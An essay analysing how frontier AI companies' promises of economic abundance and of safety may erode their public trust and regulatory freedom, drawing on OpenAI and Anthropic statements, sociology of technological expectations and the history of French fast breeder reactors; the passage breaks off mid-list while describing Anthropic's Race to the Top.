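# The petard problem: how AI companies' promises of growth and safety can turn against them

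## What the petard problem is and what AI builders promised

The companies that build the most capable AI models have made two promises. The first is that AI will bring great gains in income, science and health. The second is that the technology is dangerous, and that the world will be safer if people who take the danger seriously build it. Both promises have helped the companies justify fast and expensive development. The petard problem is the argument that these promises end up harming the companies, which lose public trust and the freedom to work without heavy regulation.

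The name comes from *Hamlet*. A petard was a small bomb, invented in France in 1579, that soldiers used to blow open gates and walls during a siege. It was primitive and very dangerous to its user. In the third act, Hamlet relishes the thought of a bomb-maker "hoist with his own petard", meaning thrown into the air by his own explosive. People now use the phrase for anyone whose own scheme brings them down. "Petard problem" is a descriptive label for the argument about AI companies, not an established term.

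### The argument in six steps

"Builders" here means the leaders of frontier AI companies and the investors who fund those companies. Frontier AI companies, also called labs, train the most capable general-purpose models.

1. Builders promised growth: AI would make the world much richer, healthier and more productive.
2. They also promised lower risk: they would study the dangers, build carefully, and hold back if they had to.
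3. They said that both promises required them to be at the frontier, and staying at the frontier takes speed and capital.
4. Speed and capital strain the safety promise.
5. The public and governments judge builders by what they promised.
6. So builders lose trust, and with it regulatory latitude, meaning the freedom to train, release and sell models without official permission, conditions or bans.

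Step 3 matters more than it seems to, because it turns two hopes into a reason to hurry. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit. Its 2018 Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also expected to need "substantial resources".

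Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI staff, gave the fullest reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which lists four reasons why safety research needs the largest models. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models; one is Constitutional AI, which trains a model to judge its own answers against written principles. Researchers also have to see how methods and risks change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic admitted that this safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology.

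The promise of growth also leads AI companies to the frontier, through the money they raise and spend. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), explained that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" followed from a belief in "universal prosperity". Axios' *Shield your eyes* (2025), a guide to the industry's utopian essays, describes the link less favorably, suggesting at the end that an industry in need of hundreds of billions of dollars may have "no choice but to promise paradise".

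Step 4 is a claim about incentives, and critics made it early. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 post, Andy Matuschak complained that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders or staff, all of whom would face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". If Anthropic meant to resist those incentives, he wrote, it owed readers a long justification. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since described the same pressure. In a January 2026 essay, quoted at length in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year", and that this prize makes it "very difficult for human civilization to impose any restraints on it at all". He called this "the trap". This comes close to conceding step 4, although Amodei was describing civilisation as a whole and did not say that his own company had given in to the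 pressure.

A small example of step 5 came in April 2026, when OpenAI published a 13-page paper of "people-first policy ideas" for the economic effects of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that many readers were asking how much to trust OpenAI's words and motives. The New Yorker had published a long investigation into Altman's trustworthiness the same day, which may have added to the doubts. Still, readers were judging a new promise by the record of the old ones, as expected in step 5.

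### How a promise can backfire

A promise can hurt its maker in three ways, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

- *Broken promise*: the company does something other than what it said. OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2019, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, described a mission "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and OpenAI later restructured around a for-profit business.
- *Taken at one's word*: others believe the company's warning and act on it against the company. AI founders told people that the product could replace them or worse, and now seem "baffled when people take them at their word", according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, an opinion piece.
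- *Costs before benefits*: people meet the costs of the build-out before they see the gains. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, so a graduate may fail to find a first job well before the promised cures arrive.

Only the broken promise requires bad conduct. A company that kept its word could still frighten voters into demanding a ban, or raise a town's electricity bills years before it had results to show for the power. The remedies also conflict. An executive who keeps warning about catastrophe may prompt others to act on the warning, but softening it invites a charge of inconsistency. Altman has faced that charge from the campaign group ControlAI, whose list of the labs' statements and actions, *Artificial Guarantees*, contrasts his remark that bad AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later, milder statements.

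### Forecasts, conditional promises and commitments

Whether a lab broke a promise depends on what kind of statement it made. Much of the disagreement over the labs' records comes from treating all their statements alike.

A forecast states what someone expects, so it can be wrong, and a person who is often wrong loses credibility, but it can't be broken the way a promise can. Early in 2025, Amodei predicted that in less than a year AI would write as much as 90% of all software code. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2026), found a year later in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that this was largely true at Anthropic. At most other businesses the share was 20% to 40%, but it would be odd to call the missed forecast a betrayal.

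A conditional promise is a promise that something good will follow if somebody does their part. In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman predicted enormous wealth from AI "if we as a society manage it responsibly". That clause struck the columnist whose piece appears in Lifeboat's *Sam Altman on the A.I. Revolution*. Altman also wrote in the essay that, without a change in public policy, most people would end up worse off than they were. The "we" in such promises can lead to a dispute. If the wealth comes and most people see little of it, the builder can say that governments failed to meet the condition, and voters can reply that they never agreed to it.

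A commitment is specific enough for an outsider to check. The best-known example is in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Someone still has to decide which rival counts as value-aligned, and OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". But an outsider can at least ask whether a rival has met the description and whether OpenAI has stopped competing and started helping.

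In *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that "we expect there will be periods" when OpenAI needs to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. The earlier commitment covered much the same subject, but this is a forecast. If no such period ever comes, OpenAI will have been wrong without breaking a promise.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in the 2023 post that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models past a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate the models' capabilities and safety. That plan led to its responsible scaling policy, which consists of published rules on which safeguards must come before more capable models.

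These distinctions weaken some of the charges against the labs. According to ControlAI, Anthropic said that it "will not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities", but then released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it advertised as raising the industry bar. Anthropic's 2023 post made a weaker statement, describing a policy of generally not publishing its capabilities research "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". ControlAI also contrasts support for making extinction risk a global priority with lobbying to have companies fined only after a catastrophe. That may be hypocritical, but it doesn't break a commitment, because nobody had promised to support a particular law.

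The strict reading settles only whether it is fair to accuse a company of breaking a promise, not whether the public will accept the accusation. Few people read the hedges, so if a chief executive has spent years describing the end of disease, the public may well treat that as a promise.

### What OpenAI promised

In 2015, Altman told a conference that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world ...". Capital Brief says he may have been joking. In 2017, he explained why OpenAI was a nonprofit: "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes that remark against OpenAI's later restructuring. OpenAI's 2018 Charter stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

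OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, contained both promises. In it, Altman wrote of "turbocharging the global economy" and then of "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". He argued that the upside was too great for society to give the technology up. The growth promise already supported the safety promise here, since it explained why a dangerous technology should be developed at all.

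Altman's later essays were more optimistic. In "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024), which Axios excerpts, he foresaw "massive prosperity" and thought superintelligence possible within "a few thousand days". He expected that fixing the climate and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. In "Three Observations" (February 2025), he wrote that "the economic growth in front of us looks astonishing", a line that PC Gamer's *In a mere decade everyone on Earth will be capable of accomplishing* quotes. He based this partly on the cost of using a given level of AI, which he said fell about tenfold every twelve months, and he expected lower prices to lead to much more use, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), he wrote that the gains to quality of life from faster science and higher productivity "will be enormous",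 as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) recorded.

OpenAI did not drop the other promise. In its post *AI progress and recommendations*, the company called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI comes closer to improving itself. But OpenAI did talk less about AGI. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* counted twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the 2026 principles.

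### The May 2023 statement

The most quoted safety statement is one sentence long. In May 2023, Capital Brief recounts, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined hundreds of researchers and executives in declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, and named pandemics and nuclear war as dangers on a similar scale. That year Altman also told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong".

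Strictly speaking, the signers promised nothing, because the sentence names no company, deadline or action. It matters to the petard problem because three heads of frontier labs had compared the danger of their own product to that of nuclear war, which governments do not leave to private firms. Anyone who wanted strict control of AI could now cite the people who make it.

### What Anthropic promised

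Amodei (2024) explained in his October essay *Machines of Loving Grace* why he had come late to promising growth. He wrote that AI companies praising the benefits of AI "can come off like propagandists", and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book". He had also wanted to put effort where it would change the outcome. He thought market forces would deliver most of the benefits anyway, while the risks depended on what people did.

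He then made some of the boldest predictions in the industry. They assume what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He described this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". With such AI, he expected biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as a proof of principle. It had just won its creators a Nobel Prize.

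Amodei was less confident about AI's effects outside the laboratory. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he was "hopeful, though not confident" that AI could bring unprecedented growth to poor countries, because economies involve human constraints that intelligence alone does not remove. He called 20% annual growth in the developing world "a dream scenario" and "perhaps a goal to aim for", in a passage extracted by the website AI for Less Suffering. He saw no strong reason to think that AI would inherently advance peace and democracy, and he warned that everything in the essay could very easily be wrong. By the test set out above, nearly all of the essay is forecast or conditional promise.

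In January 2026, Amodei published a sequel about the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which judged that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (Amodei, 2026). He listed AI companies themselves among the risks. Yet he asked governments only for limited rules for now, with stronger ones later if the evidence supported them, because he thought heavy rules can destroy economic value and may backfire. The petard problem concerns readers who take him at his word about the danger but don't accept his remedy.

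In this darker essay too, Amodei treated sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year as plausible, according to Ojha in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. He then discussed the risk that large parts of the population would find no economic role in it. In February 2026 he told the New York Times that AI could push growth to about 10% to 15%, a figure that *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) disputes. At the present rate of about 2%, an economy grows by about a third in fifteen years. At 10% it quadruples, and at 20% it becomes about fifteen times as large.

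In an interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei also proposed accepting 9% growth instead of 10% as insurance against the risks. That offer is generous only if growth would otherwise reach 10%. He thought a pause was "just not possible", given geopolitical adversaries and the "many trillions of dollars of capital" that work against even small restraints.

### Google DeepMind, Musk, Meta and the investors

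Google DeepMind's clearest contribution to the safety record is Hassabis's signature on the 2023 statement. Elon Musk, who founded the lab xAI, has mostly forecast AI's capabilities. In September 2025 he thought there might be "AI smarter than any single human at anything as soon as next year". He has gone further than Amodei on growth, endorsing an Anthropic researcher's advice to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote about abundance in "Personal Superintelligence" (July 2025) but put more emphasis on "a new era of personal empowerment".

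The investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, promised only growth. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), he called AI "our Philosopher's Stone" and wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called a death that AI could have prevented, had it not been held back, "a form of murder". He never took on the obligation in step 2, so he has no safety promise to come under strain in step 4 and no warnings about AI that could be used against him. He is exposed only if AI's harms arrive before its benefits. But the public may not keep track of who promised what, and a voter who has heard both Andreessen and Amodei may hold "AI companies" to everything both men said.

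### Which step each view disputes

Almost nobody denies that the builders said these things. Economists such as Moll and Imas dispute the growth claim in step 1. They expect AI to raise growth substantially, perhaps to 4% or 5% a year, but think rates above 10% are extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Builders who defend both promises accept step 3 and deny step 4. They argue that a careful leading company can get its rivals to match its standards, which Anthropic calls the Race to the Top. In later essays on pacing, Amodei adds that labs can slow down without stopping.

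The full petard argument needs all six steps to hold. Critics who read the warnings as a business strategy dispute step 2, because they think the talk of danger was advertising, or a bid for rules that suit the largest firms, and never a real promise of restraint. They tend to doubt step 6 as well, because such a strategy should win the labs more freedom. Others think the warnings were sincere but a serious mistake. They accept steps 5 and 6 but don't need step 4, because frightening the public would have done the damage even if the labs had kept every commitment. Some doubt step 5 and attribute public distrust to jobs, prices and a general dislike of technology companies. Others doubt step 6 because they see governments leaving the labs about as free as before.

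## The view that the promises have turned against their makers

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, resigned and accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. By the next afternoon, politicians from both parties were calling for safeguards. To people who think the promises have turned against their makers, the episode showed that a company that had promised to manage the danger had become the public's best source on how bad it was.

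Axios explained why "almost every version of the pitch" from AI labs "sounds suspicious". If the labs tell Americans that today's AI will transform their lives, many think of a tool that improves their emails and wonder why it gets so much attention. If the labs say that future AI will be vastly more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it. If they warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing".

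A company that has promised the same audience both growth and safety has no good reply, because any defense of one promise weakens the other. In the labs' defense, Axios says that their staff work with models weeks or months before the public sees them, so a warning can sound like hype simply because the evidence for it is private.

Politicians have begun to quote AI's builders against them. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that the "very people building this technology admit" the danger, according to Fortune (2026). He was preparing a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) uses Amodei's forecasts of job losses in the same way. Amodei had said in May 2025 that the makers of AI had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". The article calls his forecasts "on-record acknowledgments of foreseeable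 mass displacement", using them as a lawyer would to prove that the company knew, and sets them beside Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, read Hubinger's candid estimate as a threat.

Opinion had started to shift before Coxon resigned. In August, the technology columnist M.G. Siegler wrote in *What if Anthropic is Right?* (2026) that Anthropic's strong stances, which people had recently found almost endearing, now struck them as self-serving. When the company declined to fully support "open" models, which anyone can download, many thought it was protecting its market. Siegler attributed part of the change to Anthropic's move from underdog to presumed leader. If he is right, any company in first place would have faced some of this hostility, whatever it had promised.

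### Blaming the leaders, blaming the race

People who hold this view disagree about who is at fault. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, blames the leaders and their beliefs. He thinks insiders such as Hubinger are sincere, but he expects Altman, Musk and Amodei to say whatever suits them at the time and drop any promise that becomes inconvenient. He writes that each of the three has convinced himself that the fate of humanity depends on his company getting there first. On this account, sincerity makes matters worse, because someone who believes this can justify breaking almost any promise.

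Karpf also describes practically the whole AI safety community as part of the Rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, and compares that movement to Scientology. He offers little evidence for such a broad claim, and his argument doesn't need the claim, because even a chief executive with no ideology would have commercial reasons to abandon an inconvenient promise.

Others blame those commercial reasons directly. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* responds to the news, in early 2026, that Anthropic had dropped a central safety pledge. It calls this "a failure of the system" as well as of character, arguing that if the lab with the strongest voluntary rules could not keep them, no lab could. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* makes the same point more mildly, describing an "impossible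 choice" between growing worldwide and putting safety first.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, holds the companies jointly responsible. He was giving an interview when the Trump administration cut ties with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In TechCrunch's *The trap Anthropic built for itself*, published around 1 March 2026, he argued that Anthropic and its rivals had created the predicament by resisting binding regulation for years. They had promised to govern themselves, so when a government made demands that Anthropic thought dangerous, the company could point only to its own contract terms. Amodei complained at the time of a related problem, that the government could legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements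 and web browsing without a warrant because the law had not caught up with AI.

Some commentators drew a cruder lesson from the dispute, that a company which asks for regulation can't object when the state steps in. Robert Wiblin replied that supporters of regulation had always cared how and on what terms a government gets involved. His reply answers the charge of hypocrisy, but not Tegmark's complaint that Anthropic had left itself unprotected. The weakness in Tegmark's argument is that a government that wanted unrestricted military use might never have passed the protective law, or might have repealed it.

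The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. Better leaders could fix the problem if the current ones are the cause. But if the cause is competition and investors, new leaders would soon behave like the old ones, and only rules that bind every company would help. Anthropic looks like a test of this, because its founders left OpenAI over safety and started again under their own control. PauseAI thinks those pressures changed them anyway, while some critics say the founders had been racing all along.

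### The charge that safety-minded founders sped up AI

Critics within the AI safety community have called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists", largely because of what they did before Anthropic existed. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, some colleagues wanted to increase the size of the models gradually, but Amodei argued for going as fast as possible while holding back the release, so that OpenAI would have a lead. He wanted to train a single model on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot.

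In January 2020, he and several other future founders of Anthropic published the "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). GPT-3 followed that year with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable model. Critics say that rivals learned from these papers how to catch up, which used up the lead that was supposed to make safety work possible. Researchers at Google and Meta did press their managers for similar resources after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers.

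Safety research itself contributed. Amodei helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training models on people's judgements of their behaviour. He wanted strong language models partly to try the method on. It made the models better behaved and useful enough to sell.

The founders' part in scaling up is much easier to establish than the claim that nobody else would soon have done it. Critics guess that the founders sped up AI development by at least a few years. They point out that Google's executives did not fully commit until ChatGPT appeared, and that Chinese firms struggled to fund such a project before then. But Google had invented the transformer, the design all these models use, and some of its senior researchers already wanted to train one giant model. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 has said that many of the factual claims behind the critics'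 charge are wrong.

In November 2026, CA23 made a version of this argument about the present in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to do safety research. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some rivals' safety practices, but expects the lead to be less than a month. If both CA23 and Hao are right, Amodei has now tried much the same plan at two companies, and the first attempt helped create the competition that makes the second so difficult.

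### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists were studying how promises bind their makers long before ChatGPT. In *Promising technology*, a thesis whose cases include the worldwide race for high-definition television, Van Lente (1993) argued that "promises are converted into requirements". Others now call this process the promise-requirement cycle. It starts with a promise vague enough to attract many kinds of supporter. The supporters spell out what they expect in return and judge the work by it. If the makers fall short, they must explain themselves, revise the promise or lose support, and the cycle begins again.

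Anthropic's safety pledge went through the cycle like this:

1. *Promise.* The founders said that they would build frontier AI and put safety first.
2. *Money and allies.* Wealthy people who worried about AI invested, and prominent figures in the safety community encouraged engineers to apply.
3. *Requirement.* "Safety first" needed a definition that outsiders could check. Anthropic supplied one in its responsible scaling policy, which included a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance.
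4. *Test.* By early 2026 rivals were advancing quickly, and the pledge could have obliged Anthropic to stop while they carried on.
5. *Revision.* Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, the same month it dropped the pledge, and PauseAI concluded that the company was putting investors ahead of safety. The timing can't prove that, and Kaplan's explanation was about rivals. Still, the growth promise and the safety promise had by then become separate requirements, enforced by different groups. When they clashed, Anthropic loosened the safety promise, which the safety community could defend with little more than complaints, whereas investors could withhold billions of dollars.

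Evidence that Anthropic was punished for breaking its promise is harder to find. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, D'Ancona (2026) attacked the company in November for "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse, and contrasted them with its trillion-dollar stock market flotation. But a company that can contemplate such a flotation has not lost its investors' support. Van Lente's cycle therefore better explains why Anthropic came under pressure to break its promise than why doing so should hurt the company.

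Expectations also bind people other than the promise-maker. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) discusses this, and *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies that work to AI. Promising a technology attracts money, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. So everyone who has acted on the promise, such as an engineer who changed jobs or a minister who changed a policy, has a reason to keep supporting it and a grievance if it fails.

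Barkett compared Altman's "The Intelligence Age" with Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and found that they share four rhetorical strategies. Each man denies being a prophet but still makes prophecies, presents advanced AI as the next stage of history, admits the risks within an optimistic story, and implies that firms like his are indispensable without mentioning anything for sale. Because competitors have reason to sound different, Barkett attributes the similarity more to their firms' position than to their personalities. This supports the critics who blame the system, but two essays are a small sample, and Barkett accepts that imitation may explain part of the similarity. Barkett did not study whether readers believed the essays.

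Pierre-Benoit Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* comes closest to describing a backlash. "The bigger the promise, the stronger the reactions it triggers," he writes, and in the fight over genetically modified (GM) crops he saw each side "trapped by its own hyperbole". He also noticed that promoters tend to tell investors that a technology is entirely new and worried citizens that it is nothing unusual. Distrust grows when people hear both stories. AI builders have mostly avoided that contradiction by telling everyone that AI is new and dangerous, but this leads to the contradiction that Axios described. Amodei makes a similar argument to Joly's, at least about other people's statements. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable.

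In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls the excitement over AGI "deep hype" because its promises reach so far into an undefined future that nobody can check them now. This is a difficulty for this section's view, because a promise that nobody can check may never become a requirement. The difficulty applies more to the builders' forecasts of abundance than to their commitments. Builders are easiest to hold to their most specific promises, which unfortunately gives them a reason to be vague.

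### Nuclear power

The promoters of civil nuclear power also offered abundance from a technology that frightened people. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, looked forward to electricity "too cheap to meter", and the industry assured the public that its reactors would be safe. One French programme ran into trouble before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, which many people blame for the industry's troubles. That timing makes it easier to separate the effects of the accidents from other causes.

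Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, followed France's fast breeder programme from 1954, when French scientists returned from the United States convinced that fast breeder reactors were the future. Ordinary reactors use only a small part of the energy in uranium because they mostly waste its main isotope. A fast breeder uses that isotope and can even regenerate its fuel. Its supporters promised almost inexhaustible energy, national prestige and European unity. These promises brought in funding and specialised teams. By March 1974 a demonstration reactor, Phénix, was running at its full 250 megawatts, the size of a standard coal plant at the time, and the *Financial Times* reported that France led the world.

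Doubts about money had already begun in 1967, when civil servants and company executives who cared about returns started to gain ground on the enthusiasts. By 1969 an industrial-scale prototype looked so costly that French, Italian and West German utilities agreed to share it. Scientists began to dispute its effects on health and the environment in 1974, and huge demonstrations followed soon after the government approved construction of the full-size reactor, Superphénix, in 1976. Its defenders responded by promising more, and after the oil crisis of 1979 one claimed that breeders would turn France's own uranium into an energy reserve comparable to Saudi Arabia's.

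Away from the public argument, the cost-minded officials set an ambitious price target for future breeders, and the engineers disputed whether anyone could meet it. A promise of abundance had turned into a demand about cost, as in van Lente's cycle. The promoters postponed the fleet and reclassified Superphénix as an early prototype before finishing it. In 1994, after seven years of operation with several shutdowns, the government turned it into a research reactor.

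Cost probably did the most damage. It worried officials before the protests started, and the light-water reactor offered them a cheaper alternative. Fears about health and dependence on nuclear power did more to turn the public against the project, and the demonstrations began before Chernobyl. The promise mattered because people judged the reactor against it. Without the comparison to Saudi Arabia, a large experimental reactor that sometimes produced electricity might have passed for a respectable piece of research.

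France nevertheless went on to build a large fleet of light-water reactors, which still supply most of its electricity, so the breeder's promoters did not ruin the rest of the industry. In the United States, new reactor orders had stopped by the end of 1978, as building costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. The Three Mile Island accident hardened the opposition a few months later. Across the two countries, costs explain more of the lost support than promises do. The comparison also covers only part of the petard problem, because nuclear promoters had insisted that their product was safe, which left opponents no admission of danger to quote.

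### Why other industries get away with it

The main objection to the critics' view is that every new industry overpromises and most are not punished for it. Scholars of technological promises supply much of the evidence. Pesch observes in *Democracy versus innovation* (2019) that when a technology disappoints, its promoters blame too little money, too many laws or a society that was not ready, and their own credibility goes unexamined. Joly similarly complains that the "hype cycle", a popular chart from the consultancy Gartner, shows disillusionment as a normal stage on the way to success, so nobody has to answer for it. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), a study of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, found that patterns of hype and fields' ability to cope with disappointment both varied widely.

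Even a real backlash may not do much harm. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes a common pattern with technologies such as cars, television and the internet, in which advocates tout the benefits, problems build up, and the public demands rules. All three were regulated and still became enormous industries.

The best reply is to look at which promoters were harmed by their promises. Joly and Le Renard compare the breeder reactor with two crops in France. The promoters of hybrid corn made a modest promise after the Second World War. The first farmers to plant it made money, their neighbours copied them, and yields grew more than anyone expected. The promoters of GM corn promised in the 1990s that it would help feed the world, but opponents blocked it. Hybrid corn's promoters had to persuade few people besides the farmers who bought it, whereas GM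 corn's promoters had to persuade regulators, supermarkets and shoppers, and the breeder reactor's promoters needed public money and patience. Overpromising seems dangerous when a project depends on the consent of people who are not its customers. AI companies depend on such people for data centre sites, electricity and laws that leave them free to work. They have also made claims about their own product that no carmaker or television company ever made.

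This is a good reply, but it concedes that promises may determine how angry people get without causing the anger. Joly and Le Renard attribute the defeat of GM corn less to overselling than to unfavorable circumstances, above all the "mad cow" scare of 1996, which had made people nervous about new technology in food.

AI has been punished for unmet promises before. In a 1973 report to the British government, the mathematician James Lighthill found that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) recounts how the computer scientist James Hendler later connected that judgement with cuts in American research funding, which helped to bring on the "AI winter" of the 1980s. Hendler also blamed researchers for disowning the field's commercial successes, and cheap hardware for upsetting the way they worked. A wider review, *A Sociology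 of Expectations*, concluded that failed expectations had in some cases severely damaged whole professions and industries. But today's labs rely on private capital rather than government grants, and their models have produced far more impressive results than the research Lighthill reviewed.

### What would count against the view

The critics' view can be tested. If broken promises reduce trust, a lapse by Anthropic, which promised the most on safety, should hurt it more than a similar lapse would hurt Meta or xAI. If all three suffer equally, people are probably reacting to AI or to large technology companies, and the promises matter little.

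The timing of distrust could also help show whether costs or promises cause it. If distrust rises and falls with electricity bills and layoffs, whatever executives have been saying, that would suggest costs are the cause. A survey experiment could separate the two explanations more cleanly by showing some respondents the builders' old promises alongside their later conduct, and showing others only the conduct. If both groups had the same opinion afterward, the promises would have made no difference.

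The view also requires the loss of trust to reduce the builders' freedom, but two years after their most famous warning, they had more latitude than before. Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023, and Brookings reports that by May 2025 he was telling senators there was no need for it. By then President Trump had repealed his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Congress was considering a ten-year block on enforcing state AI laws. The mood in Congress was very different by September 2026, but a senator risks little by calling the AI race a "death machine", as Chris Murphy of Connecticut did. A law that stopped a lab from training or selling a model, passed by legislators who cited the lab's own words, would be much better evidence.

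## The builders' case for making both promises

Amodei gave the fullest answer to these critics in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he explained what Anthropic had done about it and what he wanted from Congress. He did not give up the growth promise in either essay. He repeated his hopes for medicine and added that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

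A company can consistently promise great benefits and warn of great danger, just as a surgeon may do both about the same operation. But people who believe the warning still need to defend their decision to build the technology.

### Why build it at all?

Amodei first argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on the builders' choices. Whether a terrorist can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers understand its internal workings, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

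He also thinks that if careful people refuse to build AI, careless rivals or authoritarian governments will build it anyway, because many organisations can now make powerful models. A company that abstains would lose its influence and the chance to make AI that could defend people against badly built or misused systems.

A commenter called RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on this argument below a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If Anthropic stops and the rival carries on, everyone is worse off, so stopping makes sense only if it's likely to change what the rival does. If a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to, say, 95%, Anthropic should stop only if it thinks its example has at least a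 57% chance of causing that slowdown.

But each lab judges for itself how careful it is. OpenAI's leaders could make the same calculation with the names swapped, and then both companies would race, each convinced that it was making the world safer. Something like this has already happened, when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and kept using its argument for being at the frontier.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that good practice can make the risk small without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems; the dispute is about much more capable ones. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave the critics some support in September when he wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence",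 as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

Amodei believes that safe AI is possible, but says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That is a serious promise, but it takes effect only if the company's leaders change their minds, which an outsider can't check.

### How the Race to the Top is supposed to work

Careful building makes only one company's models safer. The Race to the Top is supposed to improve everyone else's too. Amodei insists that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. It works through competition for staff, customers and reputation:

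1. Anthropic adopts a safety practice, X, and still does well commercially, so rivals can't say that X is unaffordable.
2. Some engineers choose Anthropic because of X. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down.
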